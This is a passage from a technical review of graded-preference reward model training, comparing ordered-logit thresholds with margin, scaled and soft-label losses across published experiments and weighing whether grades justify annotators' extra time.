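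The theorem's starting assumption is strict. It fails if the network can't distinguish two similar pairs that have different labels. The network then can't place both pairs correctly, and stretching the scale eventually raises the loss. Even so, when Afsharrad and colleagues trained without a safeguard, the thresholds kept growing throughout the run, and the outermost ones grew fastest.

They fix this by adding λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. They found that values of λ between 0.1 and 5 worked best, while lower values made training unstable and values above 10 constrained the thresholds too much. With λ = 1, the thresholds settled within the first 100,000 steps.

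Afsharrad and colleagues say that this penalty ensures a finite solution, but they don't prove it, and the top grade is a reason to doubt it. Even with fixed thresholds, the gradient on a "much better" pair never reaches zero, so a network that can fit such pairs freely can still lower its loss by widening their reward gaps. The rewards did stay bounded in their runs, and the penalty clearly helps. With the penalty, the unit of reward may depend on λ as well as on annotator noise.

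Training must also keep the thresholds in order, because a "better" interval that ends before it begins would have a negative probability. Afsharrad and colleagues train the logarithms of the distances between thresholds instead of the thresholds themselves:

ζ₁ = exp(α₁), ζ₂ = ζ₁ + exp(α₂), ζ₃ = ζ₂ + exp(α₃).

The exponential function is always positive, so the thresholds stay in order for any values of the α's. For example, thresholds of 0.5, 1.2 and 2.5 correspond to α's of −0.69, −0.36 and 0.26. In the symmetric version, the thresholds on the other side are the same values with a minus sign. The free version starts from the lowest threshold and adds positive distances to get the rest.

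The thresholds need a much higher learning rate than the network, 0.001 compared with 0.000001 in these experiments. With λ = 0.1, they stayed level for a while and then shifted quickly to new values. The rewards were less reliable during these shifts, so Afsharrad and colleagues excluded models saved at those points. The method therefore replaces hand-set margins with a penalty to tune and thresholds to monitor during training. That seems a fair trade, since the thresholds at least describe how annotators use the scale.

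### What is new and what is old

Afsharrad and colleagues describe their work as the first principled mathematical framework for including graded preferences in reward model training. Their claim to be first applies more to reward models than to graded preferences, because Agresti's 1992 approach already used thresholds, logistic noise and symmetry, and the case with ties goes back to Rao and Kupper. The paper cites the general literature on ordered data but none of these earlier models of paired comparisons.

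The paper's own contribution is to learn the thresholds together with a neural network that reads text, and to work out the penalty and training settings that make this stable. It also gives a formula for direct preference optimisation, which replaces the ordinary reward gap with the implicit one, but leaves testing it to future work. With a very small β, every gap could stay close to zero, and the thresholds could then do little more than reproduce how often annotators use each grade.

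### One set of thresholds for everyone

Afsharrad and colleagues use the same thresholds for all annotators and prompts, although people use scales differently. Some older models let thresholds vary between people. Cattelan describes work on taste tests and cigarette brands by Böckenholt and Dillon, who noticed that people may use only some of the available labels. Their model sorts people into groups with different thresholds and preferences. In a later model by Böckenholt, people share the same preferences, but their thresholds depend on personal characteristics and a random component.

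A survey that Cattelan uses as an example shows how a single threshold can fail. Researchers asked 303 students in Vienna which of two foreign universities they would rather attend, for every pair of six universities, and allowed "no preference". Cattelan fitted a model with normal noise and one threshold of 0.153 on each side of 0. It predicts ties in about 12% of comparisons for both pairs below:

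| Pair | Predicted ties | Observed ties |
|---|---|---|
| Milan and Barcelona | 12% | 22% |
| Paris and St. Gallen | 12% | 6% |

With about 300 answers per pair, sampling error is roughly 2 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Some pairs had more ties than expected from their difference in popularity, perhaps because many students knew little about either university. The effect on the ranking was small, however. Counting each tie as half a win for both universities gave almost the same strengths as the threshold model (0.98 versus 1.00 for London).

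For reward models, the harm from shared thresholds depends on how pairs are assigned to annotators. If developers assign pairs at random, differences between annotators mostly add noise. But if vendors handle different kinds of prompt, as in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and one vendor uses "better" more freely than the others, shared thresholds can produce larger reward gaps for that vendor's prompts.

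Separate thresholds for each vendor would need only two extra parameters per vendor on a symmetric forced-choice scale. It is harder to separate a vendor's grading habits from real differences between its prompts, though pairs that both vendors grade would help. Thresholds for each annotator are less practical when most people give few labels. Böckenholt's random component suits that case better because it assumes that individual thresholds vary around a common average, which keeps a few unusual labels from moving anyone's thresholds very far.

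### One amount of noise for every pair

The ordered logit model uses the reward gap to predict both how many people prefer A and how strong their grades are. If the noise is the same for every pair, a pair with near-unanimous votes should also get strong grades. Pairs that differ by an obvious spelling mistake are an exception, because nearly everyone prefers the correct text but only slightly.

In the earlier example, spelling and medical pairs had the same 95% win rate but grades at opposite ends of the scale. With thresholds at 0, 1 and 2.5 on each side, the fitted gaps are 0.45 for spelling and 5.4 for medicine. The medical error therefore lowers the score 12 times as much as the spelling mistake, compared with 2.3 times under Apple's soft labels. This may be an improvement for training a language model, and it partly answers Whitfill and Slocum's objection that win rates don't reflect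 importance.

The fitted model describes the votes poorly. A gap of 0.45 implies that only 61% of people prefer the text without the mistake, when 95% do. The model can't predict a higher percentage without also predicting stronger grades, which nobody gave. A version with a separate noise level for spelling pairs would fit much better. With a gap of 0.4 and about a seventh of the usual noise, it would predict that 94% of the labels are "slightly better" for the correct text and 5% are "slightly better" for the other.

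Developers can check for this problem by grouping held-out pairs with similar predicted gaps and comparing the predicted and observed shares of each label. They should check each kind of prompt separately, because too many strong grades in one kind and too few in another can cancel out overall. If direction and grade disagree in this way, the choice of model depends on the reward's purpose. Predicting votes requires variable noise or plain binary labels, but some error in predicting votes is acceptable if the reward should reflect how much a mistake matters.

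### Ordered ratings for single responses

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses "ordinal" to describe ratings of individual responses rather than grades of preference between two responses. Its Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, taken from the language model's probabilities for the nine digits. The reward is the average rating under these probabilities.

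The training data are ordinary binary preferences. The probability of a preference is the chance that a rating drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the other. Suppose there are three ratings, and A's probabilities for 1, 2 and 3 are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, while B's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A's rating is higher with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55, and B's is higher with probability 0.16. The ratings are equal with the remaining probability of 0.29, which the loss counts as a failure to predict the preference.

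Developers can label single responses "good", "normal" or "bad", which steers the ratings towards 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. The method does not use comparative grades such as "slightly better" or "much better". One could extend it by matching each grade to a range of rating differences, but someone would have to choose those ranges or learn them from the data as thresholds.

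## What the experiments show

Most experiments on graded preferences test whether a loss that uses the grades helps a reward model pick the better of two responses. Two public benchmarks recur in these experiments, RewardBench and RM-Bench. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and its score is the average accuracy over four categories: Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, and includes hard pairs in which the worse answer is presented more elaborately.

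Both benchmarks check only whether the reward model scores the better response higher. A lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 10, so a training loss could make the reward gaps much more sensible without raising the benchmark score.

### Grades against binary labels

Meta tested its margins for Llama 2 on comparisons that it had kept out of training. Because these pairs had grades, the accuracies (in %) show where the margins helped:

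| Margin for the top grade | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 3 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The margins raise accuracy by about half a point overall and by up to 1.6 points on the clearest pairs. Accuracy varies far more between grades, from 79.1% on the clearest pairs to 54.5% on the near-ties even without a margin. The reward model therefore learned most of its ability to recognise clear differences from the binary labels.

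Meta argues that accuracy on clear pairs matters most for improving the chat model. If so, the gain is more useful than its average size suggests, though it came with the more extreme rewards that Meta warned about. The overall gain is also close to the smallest the test could detect. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of its 14 weekly batches. If two reward models rank a tenth of those 14,000 pairs differently, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.3 points.

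Meta dropped the margin for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that the improvements diminished as the dataset grew, which makes sense if grades mainly make up for a shortage of comparisons. But Meta had also stopped training on the two weakest grades, so the margin could only have varied between 2 and 3. This narrower range may also have contributed to the smaller improvements.

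Wang and colleagues tested human grades more directly. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the same 6,766 pairs with each loss, then repeated the experiment from a version of the model that they had first trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The RewardBench scores were:

| Starting point | Binary | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| The same model after training on ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

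The ratings model scored 93.0 before training on any comparisons. Binary training lowered that score slightly, training with margins left it unchanged, and only the scaled loss raised it.

From the first starting point, the scaled loss beat the binary loss by 3.2 points on Chat-Hard and 2.7 on Safety, but was 1.9 points behind on Reasoning. Chat-Hard is an imperfect test of human preferences, because three of its six groups of pairs use GPT-4's judgement as the correct answer.

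How Wang and colleagues chose their models adds some doubt. For each loss, they tried three learning rates, evaluated up to four saved versions of the model from each run, and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. Choosing models by their benchmark scores inflates the results for every loss, especially one whose scores vary a lot between versions. The best learning rate for the binary loss in the first row was the highest they tried, so a higher one might have closed part of the gap.

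Wang and colleagues removed 42 of their roughly 10,000 prompts after learning that these might overlap with RewardBench, then retrained the best scaled model. Its score changed from 93.7 to 93.3. Removing so few prompts probably had little effect, which suggests that scores can differ by 0.4 between runs by chance. The scaled loss's lead of 1.0 to 1.2 points over binary labels is therefore probably real, but the margin loss's lead of 0 to 0.3 could easily be chance.

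Cleaning the labels affected the benchmark score about as much as the choice of loss did. When Wang and colleagues kept pairs whose grades varied widely instead of removing them, the score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. It fell to 92.3 when they also averaged all the labels for each pair instead of the closest three. This filtering may hide real disagreement.

Grades from a language model have produced a gain of similar size. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 grade pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data on a four-level scale and used the grades as margins. Accuracy rose from 60.8% to 61.7% on the dataset's test pairs and from 64.3% to 65.6% on pairs that GPT-4 had graded. The second gain is weaker evidence about human preferences, because GPT-4 supplied the grades for both training and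 testing.

### Margins without grades

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, seem to contradict these results. They trained Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, on about 80,000 pairs with eight different losses, and the plain Bradley-Terry loss had the highest RewardBench average:

| Loss | What it changes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Nothing | 93.8 |
| With temperature | Divides every gap by the same constant | 93.7 |
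| Focal | Gives more weight to pairs ranked wrongly or narrowly | 93.6 |
| Focal with penalty | Also discourages near-ties | 93.4 |
| Hinge | Stops pushing once the gap reaches a fixed margin | 93.3 |
| Tempered log | Changes the curve of the loss | 92.9 |
| Margin squared error | Pulls every gap towards the same number | 92.3 |
| Cross-entropy | Labels each response good or bad separately | 87.6 |

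None of these losses used a grade. The two with a margin applied the same one to every pair, regardless of how much better the preferred response was. People had labelled only 17% of the pairs, and ArmoRM, another reward model, had labelled most of the rest. The experiment is good evidence against using the same margin for every pair, but it does not test margins that depend on human grades.

It also shows that ranking first in such a table may mean little. The temperature version divides every reward gap by a constant, which changes the unit of reward but not the rankings that the network can represent. It is therefore close to a rerun of the plain loss, yet it scored 1.5 points lower on Chat and 0.7 points higher on Safety.

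The *Skywork-Reward* training data also contained about 5,000 prompts that might overlap with RewardBench. Removing them raised the score to 94.3, a gain as large as the spread among the five best losses. Liu, Zeng and colleagues expected the score to fall if the overlap was real contamination, and suspect that the preferences in many of the removed pairs conflicted with the benchmark's.

### Six ways to use the same grades

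The widest comparison of graded losses comes from Afsharrad and colleagues, who trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. This gave six reward models for each loss, and testing them on both benchmarks gave 12 scores. Averaging those scores gives:

| Loss | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | Times best out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 | 1 |
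| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 | 2 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 | 1 |
| Ordered logit, symmetric thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 | 7 |
| Ordered logit, free thresholds | 75.1 | 60.1 | 0 |
| All-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 | 1 |

The main tables compare six ways of using grades but have no row for binary labels, so they cannot show whether any of the six beats ignoring the grades.

The symmetric ordered logit model performs best overall, averaging about 2 points above the margin and scaled losses. Its average lead over the best hand-set loss in each comparison is only 0.2 points. This second figure slightly understates its advantage, because the best of three results is partly due to luck. Still, a developer who can try all three hand-set losses is unlikely to gain much by learning the thresholds.

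The scaled loss beats the margin loss in 7 of the 12 comparisons, about what chance would produce. It wins five of six on RewardBench and two of six on RM-Bench. Its advantage in *HelpSteer2-Preference* does not hold reliably for smaller models, even on the same collection of responses. The 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on HelpSteer2 scores 75.7% on RewardBench with the scaled loss, 4.5 points lower than with the margin loss.

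Part of the explanation may be that Afsharrad and colleagues ran each configuration with only one random seed, which sets the initial weights of the new layer and the order of the data. The results for free thresholds suggest that the choice of seed could matter a lot. The version with free thresholds scored up to 8 points lower than the symmetric version, even though it has only three more parameters, in a network with billions, and could have learned symmetric thresholds if they fitted best.

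Afsharrad and colleagues take this as a sign that human preferences are symmetric, but it seems at least as likely that free thresholds make training less stable. One of the models with free thresholds scored 33.6% on RM-Bench's code pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing, which looks more like a failed training run than evidence about human preferences.

Tuning may also have favoured the new methods. Afsharrad and colleagues describe a search over the learning rates and the penalty on the thresholds, and the best penalty varied by model and dataset. The search did not include alternative margins, weights or target probabilities for the older losses. This omission may matter less for margins, since a threefold difference in their size changed the average by 0.1 points in Meta's results, but the ranking of soft labels could depend heavily on the target probabilities.

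On RM-Bench, accuracy on mathematics stays between 50% and 59% for every loss and model, and most code scores are also close to 50%, so the differences in overall scores come mostly from chat and safety. On the hard pairs, 34 of the 36 reward models score below 50%, so they usually prefer the elaborate wrong answer whatever loss they were trained with.

### Smaller mistakes or a smaller scale

The direct comparison with binary labels is in a separate analysis, for one language model and one dataset. When a reward model ranks a pair wrongly, Afsharrad and colleagues measure how far ahead it puts the worse response. They call this the error margin, which has nothing to do with the margin in a margin loss. On RewardBench, they report:

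| | Binary | Symmetric ordered logit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly ranked pairs | 433 | 282 |
| Average error margin | 3.83 | 0.50 |
| Largest error margin, roughly | 20 | 2.5 |

The researchers conclude that the ordered logit model is less confident when it is wrong, and that this would make it safer for reinforcement learning. A large reward for a bad response is more dangerous during training than a small one.

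The average error margin is a poor measure of this, however, because it depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all the ordered logit model's rewards by 7.6 would raise its average error margin to 3.8 without changing how it ranks any pair.

The binary and ordered logit models' rewards are probably in different units, because several passes over a small dataset let the binary loss keep widening the gaps between rewards, while the penalty on the ordered logit model's thresholds also keeps its rewards small. In a run on HelpSteer3, the ordered logit model's average rewards on new pairs settled at about 0 to 2 for the preferred responses and −1 to −2 for the others.

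The largest errors suggest that much of the difference is due to scale. The largest error is about 5.2 times the average for the binary model and about 5.0 times the average for the ordered logit model. If the ordered logit model were avoiding extreme mistakes in particular, its largest error should be closer to its average. Settling the question would also require the average gap on correctly ranked pairs. If that gap also shrank by a factor of 7.6, the 87% reduction in the average error margin would be entirely due to scale.

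The scale of the rewards can matter in practice, because reinforcement learning usually weighs the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. But developers can correct the scale without collecting grades. Meta, for example, standardised its rewards before reinforcement learning for Llama 2.

The drop from 433 errors to 282 doesn't depend on the unit, so it is better evidence for grades. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 90.6%, a much larger gain than in the other comparisons with binary labels. But the 90.6% is hard to reconcile with the main results, where the same method, language model and dataset scored higher only on Chat (94.1%), and lower on Chat-Hard (72.8%), Safety (89.7%) and Reasoning (80.4%). The two analyses may have used different saved versions of the model, so the 5-point gain needs confirmation.

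The binary model may also have been weaker than necessary. Afsharrad and colleagues trained the models in their main experiments for eight passes over the data. Wang and colleagues found that more than one pass made their Bradley-Terry models overfit, with a much higher loss on new pairs and lower RewardBench scores. Choosing the saved version with the highest accuracy limits the damage to rankings but doesn't stop the gaps between scores from becoming too large.

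### How well a model can predict the grade

The ordered logit model predicts a grade as well as a winner, so its grades can be checked against the annotators' labels, a test that the benchmarks don't offer. Afsharrad and colleagues report that on the HelpSteer3 validation set, about 55% of predictions matched the label exactly and about 85% fell within one grade of it. On 448 HelpSteer2 test pairs, 29.7% matched exactly and 72.5% fell within one grade.

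The HelpSteer2 figure seems the better guide for a small collection. Afsharrad and colleagues chose the version of each model with the best accuracy on validation data, so the validation results are slightly optimistic. HelpSteer3 is also more than four times as large as HelpSteer2, and its grades have a different distribution.

Both percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. About 22% of the combined HelpSteer2 grades are ties and another 33% are "slightly better", so someone who labelled every pair a tie without reading it would be within one grade about 55% of the time.

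| Method | Exactly right (%) | Within one grade (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict a tie (approximate) | 22 | 55 |
| Scaled loss, thresholds added later | 10.9 | 37.1 |
| Margin loss, thresholds added later | 16.1 | 48.7 |
| Soft-label loss, thresholds added later | 12.9 | 47.8 |
| Ordered logit, thresholds learned in training | 29.7 | 72.5 |

The ordered logit model clearly beats the constant guess, though it is still wrong about the exact grade in seven cases out of ten.

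For the middle three rows, Afsharrad and colleagues took finished reward models and fitted thresholds to their reward gaps. They conclude from the poor results that thresholds have to be learned together with the rewards. But these methods did worse than labelling everything a tie, which suggests a problem with the fitting.

The likely cause is that the thresholds were fitted on the same pairs used to train the reward models. After five passes, the gaps on those pairs were probably much more accurate than the gaps on new ones. With the margin loss, 77.8% of predictions were within one grade on the training pairs, compared with 48.7% on the test pairs. Fitting the thresholds to a few hundred held-out pairs would be a fairer alternative, and would take much less computation for a developer who already has a reward model.

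### Training on corrupted grades

Afsharrad and colleagues also damaged the HelpSteer2 labels on purpose and retrained the symmetric ordered logit model. In one test, they moved a share of the labels by one level, up or down at random. In the other, they replaced a share of the labels with random ones from the seven-level scale. The RewardBench averages were:

| Share of labels changed | Moved by one level (%) | Replaced at random (%) |
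|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

Moving every label by one level did not worsen the score. Afsharrad and colleagues take this to show that the method is robust to annotators who consistently overstate or understate their preferences, and they credit the learned thresholds with correcting for it. But their procedure moves each label in a random direction, so it creates no consistent bias for the thresholds to correct. Changing every "slightly better" to "better" would be a more relevant test.

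The result may instead show that RewardBench scores depend little on exact grades. Moving a label by one level never reverses the winner. "Slightly better" becomes either "better" or a tie, and "much better" stays the same or becomes "better". The altered labels therefore keep nearly all the information about which response is better and some of the information about how much better it is.

Replacing labels at random does much more harm because it reverses some winners. A random label has a 3 in 7 chance of favouring the other response, so replacing half of all labels reverses about 21% of the preferences, and the score falls by 8.6 points. If the goal is to rank responses correctly, catching reversed preferences is therefore more urgent for a developer with a limited quality-control budget than settling whether a pair is "slightly better" or "better".

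These runs also give another estimate of chance variation. The score is 3.8 points lower with 75% of labels moved than with 100% moved, although moving more labels is very unlikely to have helped. Many of the differences between the six losses are smaller than 3.8 points.

Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted the labels for only one loss. A binary model might have performed just as well, or better when only the grades were wrong, since most of those errors would not have affected it.

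### From reward models to language models

Wang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, again on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to test whether better rankings lead to better language models. GPT-4 models judged the answers on three benchmarks. MT Bench has 80 two-part questions, with answers scored from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard measure how often a model beats a fixed opponent.

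| Model | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Binary | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Margin | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Scaled | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

The table hardly supports Wang and colleagues' claim that the scaled version performs best. On Arena Hard, the three trained models score within 0.3 points of each other, and each score has a 95% interval of almost 3 points either way. On AlpacaEval, they score within 0.7 points of each other, and each score has a standard error of about 1.7. The scaled version does lead on MT Bench, but Wang and colleagues also used MT Bench to choose which checkpoints to keep.

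The three versions also differ in the constant β, as well as in the loss. The binary version worked best with β at 0.01 and the other two with β at 0.001. Margins probably have almost no effect when β is 0.001, so it is unsurprising that the margin and binary versions perform alike.

Wang and colleagues extrapolated the weights of the scaled reward model, which raised its RewardBench score to 94.1, and used the resulting model in their main reinforcement learning runs. The language model trained with PPO scored 58.6% on Arena Hard, and the one trained with REINFORCE scored 85.0%. These results show that a reward model trained on grades can be used to train a strong language model, but they don't show how much the grades contributed, because no run used a binary reward model trained on the same pairs.

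Changing the algorithm produced a gain of 26 points, which also suggests that small differences between losses would be hard to detect at this stage. Larger differences between reward models do seem to matter. When Wang and colleagues ran PPO with an older reward model that scored 88.8 on RewardBench, the language model reached only 49.3% on Arena Hard. But the two reward models differed in base model and training data as well as loss, and only the newer one benefited from a second round of PPO.

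### Checks for a new dataset

In experiments with human-graded data and a binary baseline, the more dependable gains are about half a point to a little over one point. These gains come from particular models and datasets, and the ranking of the graded losses changes between experiments, so a developer who has collected grades should compare a few losses on their own data.

1. **Train a binary baseline on the same pairs.** It should have the same number of learning rates to choose from and the same rule for picking the final model, using pairs that play no part in the final test. Each loss needs at least three random seeds. It is also worth training one version with the grades shuffled among the pairs while the winners stay the same. If shuffled grades work as well as real ones, the gain comes from the shape of the loss, and the grades themselves are adding nothing.

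2. **Report accuracy by grade.** An overall gain could come from clear pairs, where a mistake is costly, or from near-ties, where it matters little. The test set has to be large enough to show the difference. If two reward models disagree on 10% of pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 1.7 points with 352 test pairs, the size of the *HelpSteer2-Preference* validation set. Detecting a gain of 1 point with reasonable confidence takes about 4,000 pairs, and more if each grade needs its own result.

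3. **Check calibration against individual labels.** Among pairs where the reward model gives one response a 70–80% chance of winning, that response should win about 75% of new comparisons. The labels for this test should come from single annotators, before any averaging or filtering. A margin loss will often fail this check, but the failure matters mainly if the developer wants to predict votes.

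4. **Put the rewards on a common scale before comparing errors.** A simple way is to divide the average gap on wrongly ranked pairs by the average gap on correctly ranked ones. Suppose a binary model has an average gap of 4 on its errors and 10 elsewhere, while a graded model has 0.5 and 1.25. The graded model's errors look eight times smaller, but both ratios are 0.4, so its mistakes are just as confident relative to the rest of its rewards. The largest errors deserve the same treatment, followed by a reading of the pairs themselves, since reinforcement learning is most likely to exploit the kinds of bad response that the reward model scores far too highly.

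## Deciding whether grades are worth the annotators' time

Choosing a grade takes time that annotators could spend on more comparisons. In the experiments with human grades, the more dependable gains were about half a point to a little over one point of accuracy, so grades are worthwhile only if they take little extra time. The decision depends on how much a grade adds compared with another binary label, and on how many extra seconds it takes.

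### How much one label reveals about the gap

*On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments* (Bürkner, 2022) defines Fisher information as the squared slope of the log-likelihood, averaged over the possible labels. After n comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated reward gap d is about 1/√(n × information).

For the ordered logit model, the information is

I = Σ p(1 − F_low − F_high)².

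Here p is the probability of a label, and F_low and F_high are the probabilities that the perceived gap falls below the label's lower and upper thresholds. For two equally good responses and the earlier example's thresholds of 0, ±1 and ±2.5, "A better" has p = 0.19, F_low = 0.73 and F_high = 0.92, so it contributes 0.19 × 0.66² = 0.083. The contributions of all six labels add up to 0.32. A binary label has only the threshold at 0, so the same formula gives σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which is 0.25 for these responses.

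The sum simplifies to

I = (1 − Σ p³)/3,

so no grading scale can exceed 1/3, however many levels it has. A label adds most when the possible answers are spread evenly, and least when nearly everyone gives the same answer. The table also includes a scale with only two grades on each side, with the border between them at 1.5.

| Reward gap | Binary | Two grades | Three grades | Three grades against binary |
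|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 2.9 times |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 5.5 times |

Grades add least on close pairs, where annotators split evenly between the two responses and their choices alone already provide three quarters of the information that any scale could. When the gap d is 2, grades divide the 88% who choose A into 15% "slightly better", 35% "better" and 38% "much better", which gives a much better estimate of d than the choices alone.

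Two grades give most of the gain up to a gap of about 2. A third grade helps mainly at larger gaps, where it separates clear wins from overwhelming ones.

These figures depend somewhat on the shape of the noise. Bürkner uses normal noise, treats the thresholds as known, and shows that a graded answer carries at least as much information as a binary one and at most as much as a continuous one. For two equal items, his formula gives a continuous answer up to 1.57 times the information of a binary one, compared with 1.33 times for logistic noise, so the gain on close pairs is modest in both cases.

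When one response is clearly better than the other, a grade adds information about how much better it is. This information is more useful for RLHF, which uses the sizes of the gaps between responses, than for picking the best response to a single prompt.

### A break-even rule

Suppose a binary comparison takes t seconds, a grade adds s seconds, and a graded label has R times the information of a binary one. In the same working hours, the developer gets fewer graded labels by a factor of t/(t + s). Grades pay for themselves when R is larger than (t + s)/t, or

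s < (R − 1)t.

The following times are hypothetical. In one project, annotators read long answers and check facts, which takes two minutes per comparison. In another, they compare one-line answers in 20 seconds. The last two columns give the longest time a grade could take before extra binary comparisons become a better use of the annotators' time.

| Reward gap | R | Limit for 2-minute comparisons | Limit for 20-second comparisons |
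|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28 | 34 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 1 | 1.60 | 72 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 2 | 2.85 | 222 seconds | 37 seconds |

If choosing a grade takes 15 seconds, grades are worth collecting in the first project even for close pairs, but in the second only if most pairs are fairly clear. Grades are more worthwhile when responses are long, because most of the work is reading the two responses, and choosing a grade afterwards takes little extra effort.

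The calculation should also include training time. If annotators need ten extra minutes to learn the grades and each then labels 25 pairs, about the average in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, training adds 24 seconds to every label. With 15 seconds for choosing the grade, the total is 39 seconds, which is above the limit for close pairs even in the first project. For an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs, the same training would add only 0.6 seconds per label.

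A developer can also collect grades for only some pairs. Annotators give only a direction when an existing reward model predicts a gap near zero, and a direction and a grade for all other pairs. The developer can train the ordered logit model on both kinds of label, because its probabilities for the three grades on one side add up to the Bradley-Terry probability. The rule must use the predicted gap, not the annotator's impression. If annotators could skip the grade whenever they found it hard to choose, the missing grades would come mostly from close calls, and the remaining grades would exaggerate the gaps.

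### Unknown thresholds and careless grades

The ratios so far assume that all annotators use the same thresholds and that the developer knows them. If the developer doesn't know them, a run of "much better" labels could mean a large gap or annotators who use that label freely. Suppose many people graded a single pair with a gap of 2, and the developer had to estimate the thresholds from those grades alone. The information about the gap would fall from 0.30 to 0.13 per label, only 1.2 times that of a binary label. At a gap of 0, uncertainty about symmetric thresholds doesn't reduce this information, because widening or narrowing the intervals doesn't favour either response.

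This loss mostly disappears in a large dataset because all the pairs share the same few thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues, for example, learn six thresholds from more than 8,000 training pairs. Fitting separate thresholds for each annotator would bring much of the loss back.

The table compares this ideal with two kinds of imperfect grading. In the second and third rows, half of the annotators give each stronger grade at half the usual gap, and the other half give it only at twice the usual gap. In the last row, all annotators honestly pick the side they prefer, but half of the grades are random.

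| How annotators grade | Gain over binary at d = 0 | Gain over binary at d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same known thresholds | 28% | 185% |
| Different thresholds, known for each annotator | 24% | 144% |
| Different thresholds, not known who uses which | 15% | 87% |
| Same thresholds, half of the grades random | 7% | 43% |

Different thresholds roughly halve the gain, and random grades remove about three quarters of it. In the project with two-minute comparisons, the limit for a close pair falls from 34 seconds to 8 when half of the grades are random. These figures assume that the loss accounts for the imperfections. A loss that treats every grade as reliable could do worse than one that ignores grades.

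### Grades that average to the share of votes

Liu and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion by assuming that the numbers assigned to a pair's labels average to the share of people who prefer the first response. They use each label's number as the target in the soft-label loss.

They first show that such labels always exist. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, and the scale has the values 0 (worse), 0.5 (same) and 1 (better). If 40% of labels are "same" and 60% are "better", the average label is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. The same construction works for any share and any scale from 0 to 1, using the two scale values on either side of the share.

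Every scale that meets the assumption leads to the same average loss with unlimited data, because the soft-label loss is linear in the label. Finer scales help when data is limited, because their labels are less noisy. For example, tossing a biased coin that gives "better" 75% of the time turns a graded label of 0.75 into a binary label with the same average but added randomness.

Liu and colleagues measure the effect of this randomness with Rademacher complexity, which describes how closely a family of models can fit random signs. A lower value gives a tighter bound on the difference between training loss and loss on new data. They prove that graded labels never give a higher complexity than binary labels. The proof doesn't show how much lower the complexity is, and comparing five levels with three requires a further condition.

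The gain depends on how widely the grades spread around the true share. If 60% of people prefer A, a binary label has a variance of 0.24. With the construction on three levels, 80% of labels are "same" and 20% are "better", so the variance is only 0.04 and one label estimates the share as precisely as six binary ones. Under the ordered logit model, a pair with the same 60% share gains only about a third from three grades.

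The two calculations disagree because they assume different things about annotators. In the ordered logit model, annotators report their own noisy impressions, so many of the 40% who prefer B will still say so on a scale with more levels. In Liu and colleagues' construction, nobody chooses B once "same" is available. For that to happen, annotators would have to set aside their own taste and give nearly the same estimate of what everyone else thinks.

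### Experiments with simulated grades

Liu and colleagues tested their theory with labels constructed this way, not with labels from people. They scored every response in a public dataset of 77,016 pairs with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. The original reward gaps implied near-certainty on most pairs, so they divided each gap by 20/3 before converting it into a probability. The most common probabilities were then between 0.6 and 0.7, a range they chose to resemble the many weak preferences in HelpSteer2 and another dataset.

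From these probabilities they generated binary labels, three-level labels (better, same, worse) and five-level labels with the values 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. They also trained on the exact probabilities. The RewardBench accuracies (in %) are averages over five runs for each of two small language models:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7 | 82.4 |
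| Three levels | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9 | 87.0 |

Most of the gain comes from adding "same", which raises accuracy by about 3.5 points for both models. Moving to five levels, the only step that adds "slightly better", raises accuracy by 0.8 points for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma, so the experiment is better evidence for collecting ties than for collecting grades.

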